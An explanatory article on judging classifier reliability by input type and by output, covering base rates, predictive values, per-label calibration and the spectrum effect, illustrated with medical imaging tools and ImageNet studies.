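# Where a classifier can be trusted: reliability by type of input and type of output

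## What an overall accuracy figure averages over

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories, such as chest scans into diseased and healthy, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples with known answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The developers then try the finished classifier on further examples, called the test set, and report its aggregate accuracy, which is the share it got right.

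A classifier with high overall accuracy can still do badly on one kind of case, or be wrong half the time when it gives one particular answer. Someone using it to interpret a scan needs to know how often it is right on similar scans and how often it is right when it gives that answer. This requires reporting accuracy separately for each type of input and each output. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, and rarely found results broken down by subgroup.

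### From input to output

Most classifiers take an input, such as an image or a set of measurements, and compute a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. They then compare the score with a threshold and give one answer if the score reaches it and the other if it doesn't.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as a case study. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Doctors often use a threshold as low as 10% because missing a cancer does far more harm than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each needed one. The classification therefore depends on a judgement about the relative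 harm of the two mistakes as well as on the model.

At that threshold the model put 578 women in the high-risk group and 316 in the low-risk group. Comparing these classifications with the truth gives four counts, called a confusion matrix.

| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 true positives | 164 false positives (false alarms) |
| Low risk | 20 false negatives (missed cases) | 296 true negatives |

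Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, (414 + 296) / 894 = 79.4%. The base rate is the share of cases that have cancer, 434 / 894 = 48.5%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the classifier flags, 414 / 434 = 95.4%, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it clears, 296 / 460 = 64.3%. Much of the gap between sensitivity and specificity comes from the low threshold, at which the classifier catches nearly every cancer but also raises many false alarms.

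Two other measures use the scores directly and need no threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case. The ovarian data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX's AUROC of 0.91 means that the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 182,000 of them. Guessing would give 0.5. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The simplest check compares the sum of the probabilities with the number of cancers. ADNEX's probabilities added up to about 353, but there were 434 cancers, a ratio of 434 / 353 = 1.23, so its predicted risks were too low for these patients. AUROC cannot reveal this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by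 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

Accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer. Correcting the probabilities to fit the new patients improved calibration but lowered accuracy at the 10% threshold. The corrected probabilities were higher, so more women crossed the threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. The doctors had chosen 10% because they considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm.

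### One figure, two sets of weights

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier for a disease on 10,000 chest images. A fixed machine took 9,000 of them, and 450 of those show the disease. A portable machine, which staff wheel to patients too ill to leave their beds, took the other 1,000, and 200 of those show it. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96 on the fixed machine's images, but a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80 on the portable machine's images.

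| Invented example | Images | True positives | Missed cases | False alarms | True negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 9,000 | 405 | 45 | 342 | 8,208 | 95.7% |
| Portable machine | 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 160 | 640 | 76.0% |
| All images | 10,000 | 525 | 125 | 502 | 8,848 | 93.7% |

Each machine's images form a stratum, a subset of cases that share a stated property. Because the hospital knows which machine took an image before the classifier answers, the machine also defines an input type. Write P(g) for the share of test cases in stratum g. Aggregate accuracy is then

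accuracy = Σ P(g) × accuracy in g

which here comes to 0.9 × 95.7% + 0.1 × 76.0% = 93.7%.

The same 10,000 images also divide by output type, that is, by the answer the classifier gave:

accuracy = Σ P(output) × share correct given that output

The invented classifier flagged 1,027 images, of which 525 were diseased (51.1%), and cleared 8,973, of which 8,848 were healthy (98.6%). Statisticians call these two percentages predictive values. Weighting each by its share of the images gives 0.1027 × 51.1% + 0.8973 × 98.6%, which is again 93.7%. Barely half of the flags are right, but this lowers the overall accuracy only a little because clearances get nearly nine times the weight of flags.

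The weights P(g) describe the hospital's collection of test images and have nothing to do with the model. If half of the images had come from the portable machine, the accuracy would have been 0.5 × 95.7% + 0.5 × 76.0%, or just under 86%, with the same classifier at the same threshold. Nor is the accuracy within a stratum a fixed property of the classifier, since it depends on the base rate there:

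accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

For the fixed machine this gives 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 95.7%. If half of its images showed disease, accuracy would be 93.0%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Reporting sensitivity instead of accuracy still averages over the two machines. The overall sensitivity in the example is 525 / 650 = 80.8%, but it is 90% on one machine and 60% on the other.

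A change in the mix of cases can be hard to notice, even for people trying to prevent it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers competed for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points; the best model went from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most one point either way. Overfitting, the tuning of models to the old test images over years of competition, should have hurt the later models most, but they lost less accuracy than the early ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept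 only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. This explanation fits the pattern of the drops better than the alternatives do, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### The rule that always answers "no disease"

In the invented example, 9,350 of the 10,000 images show no disease, so a rule that ignores the image and always answers "no disease" scores 93.5%. The classifier scores 93.7%, which is 23 more correct answers. Compared with the rule, it gains 525 correct answers from true positives and loses 502 from false alarms. On the portable machine, it gains 120 and loses 160, so it gets 40 fewer images right than the rule and scores 76.0% against the rule's 80.0%.

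The objection to overall accuracy figures is older than computers. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that, within two months of Finley's publishing his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Gilbert said the mistake was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. The counts support his point, since 2,680 of Finley's 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts were correct, but only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were. The overall figure also averaged over months, with 94.3% of forecasts correct in March and 98.2% in April.

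Despite its accuracy, Gilbert's rule would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley forecast. The comparison discredits accuracy as a measure here more than it discredits Finley. The same is true of the invented classifier on the portable machine, which finds 120 of 200 sick patients but raises 160 false alarms. A hospital might or might not find that acceptable, depending on how harmful false alarms and missed cases are, but accuracy counts both errors equally. Van Calster and colleagues note that the further the base rate is from one half, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by giving everybody the more common answer. Working out that baseline first helps in interpreting a figure like 93.7%.

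### What 93.7% is good for

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a test score as a measurement. They argue that an inference from the test set to new cases is sound if the test data are independent of the model (for instance, its developers did not train on them), the test cases are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. If the invented hospital's test meets the conditions, 93.7% is a fair estimate of how often the classifier will be right over a long run of new images from the same two machines, in the same proportions and with the same amount of disease.

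That finding is real but narrow. It gives no success rate for images from the portable machine, so a clinic that owns only portable machines cannot use it, and it gives none for images that the classifier has just flagged. It also doesn't show which kinds of error the classifier made. The 627 mistakes could be missed cases and false alarms in almost any proportion, and could even all be missed cases, since 650 of the images were diseased. Whether to use the classifier is a further question, for which Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions about the usefulness of the resulting decisions, their fairness across subgroups and their wider effects.

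Aggregate figures are much better for comparing models than for judging whether one model is good enough, two questions that Hutchinson and colleagues separate. If two models are tested on the same data, the weights P(g) are identical for both, so a difference in the mix of cases cannot explain the gap between their scores. The ranking of models also tends to stay the same on a new test set, even when their scores change. Recht and colleagues found the ranking almost unchanged on the rebuilt ImageNet, where one model stayed 21st although its score fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) similarly reports that deliberately varying the mix of test data affected rankings less than it affected absolute performance.

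This stability is an empirical pattern that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. When two classifiers have different strengths, changing the weights can change which one is more accurate overall. In the invented example, the classifier is 0.7 points more accurate than the "no disease" rule on the fixed machine and 4 points less accurate on the portable one, so the rule has the higher overall accuracy once portable images make up more than about 15% of the total. The ImageNet models kept their order because the better ones were better on almost all types of input.

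Rankings have been less stable for language models, which can attempt almost any task put to them in words. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how, when a test combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the comparison can reorder the leaders. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, find contradictory rankings even among tests of similar skills. They propose giving every model the same additional training for a test before running it, so that no model has an advantage from having seen more of that kind of material. This compares the models' potential, which may help a developer choosing one to build on but is less useful to someone who has to rely on a model without further training.

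## Checking how often each kind of output is right

Checking how often each output is right requires no new data, because the confusion matrix already contains the counts. Sensitivity describes patients who have the condition and specificity describes those who don't, but a doctor reading a result doesn't know which group the patient is in. The doctor needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, or the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of clearances that are correct, depending on the result.

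### From sensitivity to predictive value

In the invented chest-image example, sensitivity is the 525 true positives divided by the 650 diseased images, and PPV is the same 525 divided by the 1,027 flagged images.

Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. Write π for the base rate. The share of all cases that are both diseased and flagged is π × sensitivity, and the share that are healthy but flagged is (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). Together these make up all the flags, so

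PPV = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The same reasoning for clearances gives

NPV = (1 − π) × specificity / [(1 − π) × specificity + π × (1 − sensitivity)]

With both machines combined, the invented example has a base rate of 6.5%, a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 94.6%. The PPV is therefore 0.0525 / (0.0525 + 0.0502) = 51.1%, and the NPV is 0.8848 / (0.8848 + 0.0125) = 98.6%.

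The role of the base rate is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. In the example, the ratio is about 15, so a flag raises the odds from 650 to 9,350, or about 1 to 14, to roughly even. The base rate isn't part of the likelihood ratio, but it alone determines the odds before the flag.

### A fracture detector at different base rates

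In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested CINA-CSpine, a commercial program that looks for acute fractures of the neck bones on CT scans. At least one author is affiliated with Avicenna.AI, which makes the program. Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, judged which scans showed a fracture without seeing the program's output. They found fractures in 155 of the 328 scans. The program flagged 140 of those 155 (sensitivity 90.3%) and cleared 159 of the other 173 (specificity 91.9%). Of its 154 flags, 140 were correct (PPV 90.9%), as were 159 of its 174 clearances (NPV 91.4%).

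It matters which of the four figures a doctor looks at, even though all are close to 91%. They agree only because nearly half the scans showed a fracture, a proportion set by the study's design. Sung and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 137 scans with a fracture and 137 without, and collected scans until they had enough of each. This is a sensible way to measure sensitivity and specificity, but the resulting PPV and NPV apply to a mix of patients that no emergency department sees.

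Several hospitals have published how often neck scans of injured patients show a fracture. *Concurrent emergency head and cervical spine CT utilization* (Vartiainen, Luoto and colleagues, 2026) reports fractures in 457 of 9,359 patients (4.9%) at a Finnish hospital over ten years. *Factors Associated with Overutilization of Computed Tomography of the Cervical Spine* (Chamberlin, Canellas and colleagues, 2023) reports them in 21 of 889 patients (2.4%) at four American emergency departments. *Epidemiology and Characteristics of Cervical Spine Injury* (Umana, Khan and colleagues, 2018) reports neck injuries in 76 of 808 scanned patients (9.4%) at an Irish hospital. The table applies the program's measured sensitivity and specificity to each of these rates, and to a hypothetical ward where 2% of scans show a fracture.

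| Scans | Share with a fracture | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of Sung and colleagues | 47.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Irish hospital, Umana and colleagues | 9.4% | 54% | 98.9% |
| Finnish hospital, Vartiainen and colleagues | 4.9% | 36% | 99.5% |
| American departments, Chamberlin and colleagues | 2.4% | 21% | 99.7% |
| Hypothetical ward | 2.0% | 19% | 99.8% |

Out of 10,000 scans on the hypothetical ward, 200 show a fracture. The program flags about 181 of them, along with about 793 of the 9,800 scans that show none, so roughly four flags in five are false alarms. A flag still raises the chance of a fracture from 2% to 19%, which is a good reason to read that scan first, and US regulators have cleared the program for this kind of prioritisation. The NPV is 99.8%, mostly because 98% of these patients have no fracture to begin with. If the program doesn't flag a scan, the chance of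 a fracture falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

The base rate can change within one hospital. At the Finnish hospital, the number of scans per year grew nearly fivefold while the number of fractures stayed fairly stable, so the share of scans with a fracture fell from 7.1% in the first half of the decade to 3.9% in the second. With an unchanged program, the PPV would have fallen from 46% to 31%. The base rate also depends on what a doctor finds when examining the patient before the scan. Chamberlin and colleagues checked patients for five warning signs, such as tenderness over the spine, and found fractures in 3.7% of those with at least one sign and 0.5% of those with none. At those rates, the PPV would be about 30% in the first group and 6% in the second.

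Every row of the table except the first assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new patients. The study allows a small test of this assumption because its scans came from different sources. At an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, 72% of the scans showed a fracture, compared with 4.6% at a similar French company. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between the two. Using the American company's sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts a PPV of 30% at the French company. The observed PPV there was 36% (5 correct flags out of 14), compared with 96% (115 out of 120) at the American company. With only 14 flags, the agreement between 30% and 36% is rough (the 95% interval for the observed value runs from about 13% to 65%). Overall accuracy was slightly higher at the French company, 92.3% against 90.3%, although most of the flags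 there were wrong. Sung and colleagues describe performance as stable across the sources, which fits the results for sensitivity and specificity but not for PPV.

There are also reasons to expect some change. Sensitivity can differ between groups of patients. In all 15 fractures that the program missed, the bone had moved slightly or not at all, so a hospital that sees more of these fractures should expect more misses. Sung and colleagues also excluded eight scans on which the radiologists could not agree or could not decide, and these were probably harder than average. The definitions differ too, since the program doesn't look for compression fractures and the Irish figure covers neck injuries in general.

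When fractures are rare, an error in the estimated specificity changes the PPV far more than an error in the estimated sensitivity. The study's 95% interval for specificity runs from 86.8% to 95.5%, which moves the PPV on the 2% ward from 12% to 29%. Across the interval for sensitivity, 84.5% to 94.5%, the PPV rises only from 18% to 19%. A hospital that wants to know how often a flag is right should therefore first check what share of its own fracture-free scans the program flags.

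### Precision and recall for each label

The fracture program also draws boxes around suspected fractures and names the affected vertebra. Of 192 boxes, 162 (84.4%) were in the right place, and of 186 vertebra names, 181 (97.3%) were correct. A radiologist can therefore rely more on the vertebra name than on the box.

When a classifier chooses among many labels, the confusion matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Dividing a diagonal count by its row total gives the label's recall, which is its sensitivity. Dividing by the column total gives its precision, which is its PPV. Bayes' theorem works as before, except that the false alarms now come from every other label:

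precision of "dog" = π(dog) × recall of "dog" / Σ π(j) × share of j images called "dog"

where the sum runs over all true labels j. If cats become more common among the photographs, the precision of "dog" falls, because the classifier has more cats to mistake for dogs.

The "per-class accuracy" that researchers publish is usually recall. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classifies 100% of the images in its best ImageNet class and 16% in its worst. The classes are balanced, so a shortage of training examples cannot explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues found that the features the network extracts from images vary more within the hard classes.

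The pattern also appears in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles with only ten classes. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) gives results for seven variants of a network trained by an unconventional method. Overall accuracy was about 91% in all seven, but recall was between 74.5% and 80.2% for cats and above 94% for ships, trucks and cars. The variant that recognised the most cats had the lowest overall accuracy, 90.95%, so someone choosing by overall accuracy would have rejected the best variant for finding cats. *GF-Score* (2026) instead measures how far an image can change before the classifier's answer might change. By that measure, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models.

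The chance that an answer of "cat" is correct has to be calculated from the columns of the matrix, because none of these figures gives it. Confusion between cats and dogs was the most common error in all seven variants of the network. Each cat that a network calls a dog lowers both the recall of "cat" and the precision of "dog", so the weakness that the published figures show for cats is also a reason to doubt the answer "dog".

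Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, 625 ImageNet photographs with four possible labels for each. When they drew the three wrong labels at random, GPT-4o chose the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time. When they used a confusion matrix to pick wrong labels that another model, EVA-02, tended to confuse with the right one, the figure fell to 90.7%. With all 1,000 labels to choose from, it was 74.7%. EVA-02's confusions partly predicted GPT-4o's, which suggests that they come from real similarities between the classes as well as from the quirks of one model. If confusing two labels does no harm, a user can merge them and get a more reliable but less specific answer.

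A language model can also give an answer that isn't on the list. GPT-4o did this on 5.3% of all images, but on 16.4% of those in which human annotators found none of the listed objects. Such images made up 4.3% of the collection, so by Bayes' theorem they account for about 13% of the off-list answers. An off-list answer is therefore weak evidence that no label fits. Kisel and colleagues convert each off-list answer to the listed label closest in meaning, which improves the accuracy score but discards that evidence.

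A label can also score poorly because the test set's own labels are faulty. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test ImageNet models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, and found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake, which they confirmed by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. Under the old labels, a classifier that correctly answered "sidewinder" would have lost precision for that label. Some pairs of labels, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", mean the same thing, so a classifier forced to choose between them can do little better than guess.

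With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, since any correct label now counts when an image has several. The annotators also saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced them. Still, anyone who finds low precision for a label should check a sample of the supposed errors before blaming the classifier.

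### Trust scores

Precision treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. An early attempt to combine correctness and confidence in a score for each label came from Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*. They reasoned that people lose trust in someone who is confidently wrong, and also in someone who is right but hesitant. If C is the classifier's confidence in its answer, between 0 and 1, the trust score of that answer is

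C^α if the answer is correct, and (1 − C)^β if it is wrong

The exponents set how strongly confidence raises the score of a correct answer and lowers the score of a wrong one. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so a correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores 0.1. They call the distribution of scores for one label its trust density. The average scores for all the labels make up what they call the trust spectrum, and the average over the whole spectrum is the NetTrustScore.

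They applied this to four image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 had the highest NetTrustScore, 0.776, with 75.6% of its answers correct. Its average confidence was 0.887 when it was right and 0.565 when it was wrong, which gives the score: 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.776. MobileNet-V1, the least accurate at 64.5%, scored 0.713. The four models ranked in the same order by NetTrustScore as by accuracy, so the new score added little for comparing whole models.

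The breakdown by label was more informative. All four classifiers had very low trust scores for "screen" and "monitor". These words often describe the same object, so the low scores may have the same cause as the trouble with "laptop" and "notebook computer". For "screen", ResNet-50's scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so few of its individual answers scored near the average. The classifiers differed most on "hammer", where ResNet-50 did much better than the others.

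With both exponents at 1, the trust score rewards overstated confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time when it gives a certain label. Its average trust score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if its stated confidence is always 70%, but 0.70 if its stated confidence is always 100%. Using the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) as a penalty avoids this problem, because the average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence is 70%.

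Wong and colleagues also leave unclear which cases belong to a label. They define z as the correct answer to a question, but describe the trust density as covering the questions "answered as a given answer z". Grouping by the correct answer gives something like recall, and grouping by the classifier's answer gives something like precision. Only the second grouping helps someone who has the classifier's answer but doesn't know the correct one.

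### Confidence as part of the output

A single PPV averages over weak and strong flags. At the 10% threshold, 72% of the flags from ADNEX, an ovarian-tumour model, were correct, but that figure covers women with a predicted risk of 11% as well as women at 95%. It makes sense to treat confidence as part of the output and calculate accuracy separately for each combination of label and confidence.

An evaluator runs the classifier on test cases that played no part in training and records each label it gives, its stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. The evaluator then divides the confidence scale into bands. For each label and band, they count the answers, calculate the share that were correct and compare that share with the average confidence in the band. The following figures for an image classifier with three labels are invented, and separate from the chest-image example.

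| Answer given (invented) | Confidence about 70% | Confidence about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| "Ship" | 80 of 100 correct (80%) | 480 of 500 correct (96%) |
| "Dog" | 114 of 150 correct (76%) | 282 of 300 correct (94%) |
| "Cat" | 86 of 150 correct (57%) | 138 of 200 correct (69%) |
| All answers | 280 of 400 correct (70%) | 900 of 1,000 correct (90%) |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration, since accuracy matches confidence in both bands. The usual summary of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, would be zero. Yet when this classifier answers "cat" with 90% confidence, it is wrong almost a third of the time. Its "ship" and "dog" answers are right more often than it claims, and in the totals they exactly cancel the overconfidence about cats. The same averaging that hides a weak machine in an overall accuracy figure hides a weak label here. Calibration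 over all outputs requires that

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

whereas calibration for each label requires that

P(correct | confidence = c, answer = k) = c for every label k

The first condition follows from the second, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

Rescaling all the confidences with a single rule, a common repair for poor calibration, would not help here because the rule would have to turn 90% into 69% for "cat" and into 96% for "ship". A separate correction for each label would work, as would giving users the table itself. A system could also withhold its answer more readily for some labels than for others.

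This check needs a lot of test data. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so ten confidence bands would make 10,000 cells, and 50,000 test images would put an average of five in each. Five images are too few to tell whether an answer is right 90% or 70% of the time. A developer can instead use two or three wide bands, combine similar labels, or collect extra test cases for the few answers where a mistake would be serious. The base rate also affects these cells, as it affects any PPV. If cats were rarer in use than in the test, the invented classifier's "cat" answers would probably be right even less often than the table shows.

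## Checking how performance changes with the kind of input

The neck-fracture table applies to new patients only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same for them. Both may differ, because every hospital and screening programme has its own mix of easy and hard cases.

### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, examined why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. They reviewed a series of investigations and found that some had included too narrow a range of diseased and healthy patients, which can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. One example was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some cancers release into the blood. Researchers now call variation in a test's performance between groups of patients the spectrum effect,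 or spectrum bias.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the effect to borderline cases. Many diseases come in degrees and every test has some error, so a test misclassifies people near the cut-off more often than people far from it. Suppose that diabetes means a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L, and that readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 0.5. A patient whose true level is 7.1 will get a reading below 7.0 about 42% of the time. A patient at 9.0 almost never will. Sensitivity is an average over such patients:

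sensitivity = Σ share of true cases of kind s × share of kind s that the test flags

If half of the diabetics in a study are at 7.1 and half at 9.0, the sensitivity is 79%. If nine in ten are at 7.1 and the rest at 9.0, the same test with the same cut-off has a sensitivity of 62%. Sensitivity is an average over the people with the disease, and specificity is an average over the people without it.

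A test can perform differently in two populations with the same base rate, so knowing the base rate is not enough to correct for the difference. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When everyone's true values clustered around one average, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, the figures were 98% and 99%. Researchers can create the second pattern by recruiting hospital patients as cases and people from the community as controls.

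They also give a hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another study, of the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. The doctor uses the correct base rate of 10% in both cases, but Bayes' theorem gives a PPV of 78% with the first study's figures and 50% with the second's.

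*Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports an AUROC of 0.941 from a case-control study, and estimates that it would fall to between 0.69 and 0.79 among emergency patients. That estimate is based on earlier reviews, not new measurements. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) measured such a difference for the urinary infection dipstick test in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*. Clinicians examined 366 adults and recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated probability of infection before anyone ran the test. Sensitivity was 92% in the 107 patients they had judged more likely than not to be infected, and 56% in the other 259.

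The effect is common but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between the base rate and sensitivity or specificity.

### Choosing strata before seeing the results

A stratified evaluation starts with a list of properties that might make a case easier or harder. The evaluator should write this list before looking at any results, because someone who has seen them can move the boundary between age groups until a performance gap appears or vanishes. Among dozens of possible splits, a few will also show a gap by chance.

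| Property of | Examples from breast screening | When the user knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Age, breast density, earlier surgery | Before the output, or from the image |
| The recording | Make and model of machine, software, number of views | When the image arrives |
| The setting | Screening service, first or repeat visit | Before the image |
| The condition | Type, size and stage of the cancer | After diagnosis |

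Specialists can name the cases they find difficult. The developer's documents may also show which kinds of case were rare in the training data or missing from earlier tests. Each of these is worth testing as a separate stratum if it will occur in use.

Next, the evaluator sets the boundaries of each stratum and counts the true cases and non-cases in it. A sensitivity estimated from twenty true cases is imprecise, so the evaluator may need to merge similar strata or collect more cases. After running the classifier, the evaluator reports results for every stratum on the list, including those where performance does not differ. Usher-Smith and colleagues also ask researchers to describe how severe the disease was among their participants, so that doctors can compare those participants with their own patients.

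Properties of the person, the recording and the setting can guide how someone uses an output, because the user knows them when the output arrives. In the invented chest-image example, splitting the results by both machine and answer gives four predictive values.

| Invented example | Flags that are correct | Clearances that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 405 of 747 (54.2%) | 8,208 of 8,253 (99.5%) |
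| Portable machine | 120 of 280 (42.9%) | 640 of 720 (88.9%) |
| All images | 525 of 1,027 (51.1%) | 8,848 of 8,973 (98.6%) |

Although 98.6% of all clearances are correct, one in nine clearances of portable images is wrong. Staff could therefore have a radiologist check the cleared portable images and accept the other clearances without review.

Nobody can use tumour size in this way, because it is unknown until someone finds the tumour. Splitting results by size, type or stage can only show which cases the classifier misses, though this can help a hospital with an unusual mix of patients predict its own sensitivity.

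*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Most of these women had been screened in 2015 and 2016, and the researchers followed them for 39 months. They counted 2,001 cancers and grouped them by when doctors had found them.

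| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share that the program flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between this screening and the next | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening, three years later | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

For the same program at the same threshold, a study with a short follow-up would report a sensitivity of 91%, and one with a long follow-up would report 54%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so the lower figure doesn't show that the program is poor. The human first reader found 43.7% of all the cancers. Splitting the cancers by when they appear doesn't help a woman whom the program has just cleared, because she cannot know whether she has one of the later ones.

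### Earlier surgery and dense breasts

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) grouped women by their history of breast procedures, which doctors know before the scan. It compared women who had had breast surgery, women with a biopsy clip but no surgery, and women with neither. Surgery leaves scars that can look like cancer, and a clip, a small marker that doctors often leave after a biopsy, also shows up on the image. The study used 24,427 screening mammograms made at one American academic institution between August 2024 and February 2025. A commercial program, Transpara, had rated each one as low, intermediate or elevated risk, and the study counted the cancers that doctors confirmed within a year.

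| | Neither | Breast surgery | Clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| Cancers rated intermediate or elevated | 151 (92.1%) | 19 (90.5%) | 18 (90.0%) |
| Cancer-free mammograms rated elevated | 514 (2.7%) | 156 (5.9%) | 154 (6.2%) |
| Elevated ratings that were correct | 81 of 595 (13.6%) | 9 of 165 (5.5%) | 8 of 162 (4.9%) |
| Low ratings that missed a cancer | 13 of 12,324 (0.1%) | 2 of 1,369 (0.1%) | 2 of 1,291 (0.2%) |

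PPV fell from 13.6% to about 5% mostly because false alarms were more than twice as common after surgery or with a clip. The base rate cannot explain the fall, since about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer in every group. An elevated rating multiplied the odds of cancer by about 18 in women with neither, by 7 after surgery and by 6 with a clip. In the examples Ambinder and colleagues show, the program marked two clips and an old surgical scar as suspicious. Women in the surgery group were on average eight years older than those with neither, so surgery may not be the whole cause.

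An elevated rating still matters for these women, because it raises the chance of cancer about sixfold. But radiologists who rely on the manufacturer's guide would expect 167 cancers per 1,000 elevated ratings, and the true number after surgery was about 55. A low rating was almost equally reliable in all three groups.

Ambinder and colleagues had too few cancers in their study to support their conclusion that sensitivity was preserved. The two smaller groups had about 20 cancers each, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 70% to 97%. Those intervals rule out a very large drop in sensitivity but not a drop of 15 points. When the researchers counted only elevated ratings, sensitivity was 49.4% in women with neither surgery nor a clip, 42.9% after surgery and 40.0% with a clip. In groups this small, those differences could easily be due to chance.

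Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. In *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)*, Yamaguchi, Koyama and colleagues (2025) built a program for Japanese women, who tend to have denser breasts than Western women. They collected mammograms from 63 institutions and kept 2,059 for the final test, of which 505 showed cancer. Sensitivity was 83.5%, specificity 84.7% and AUROC 0.841. They describe the program's accuracy as "almost consistent" across breast density, type of finding, type of cancer and make of machine, although AUROC ranged from 0.639 to 0.906.

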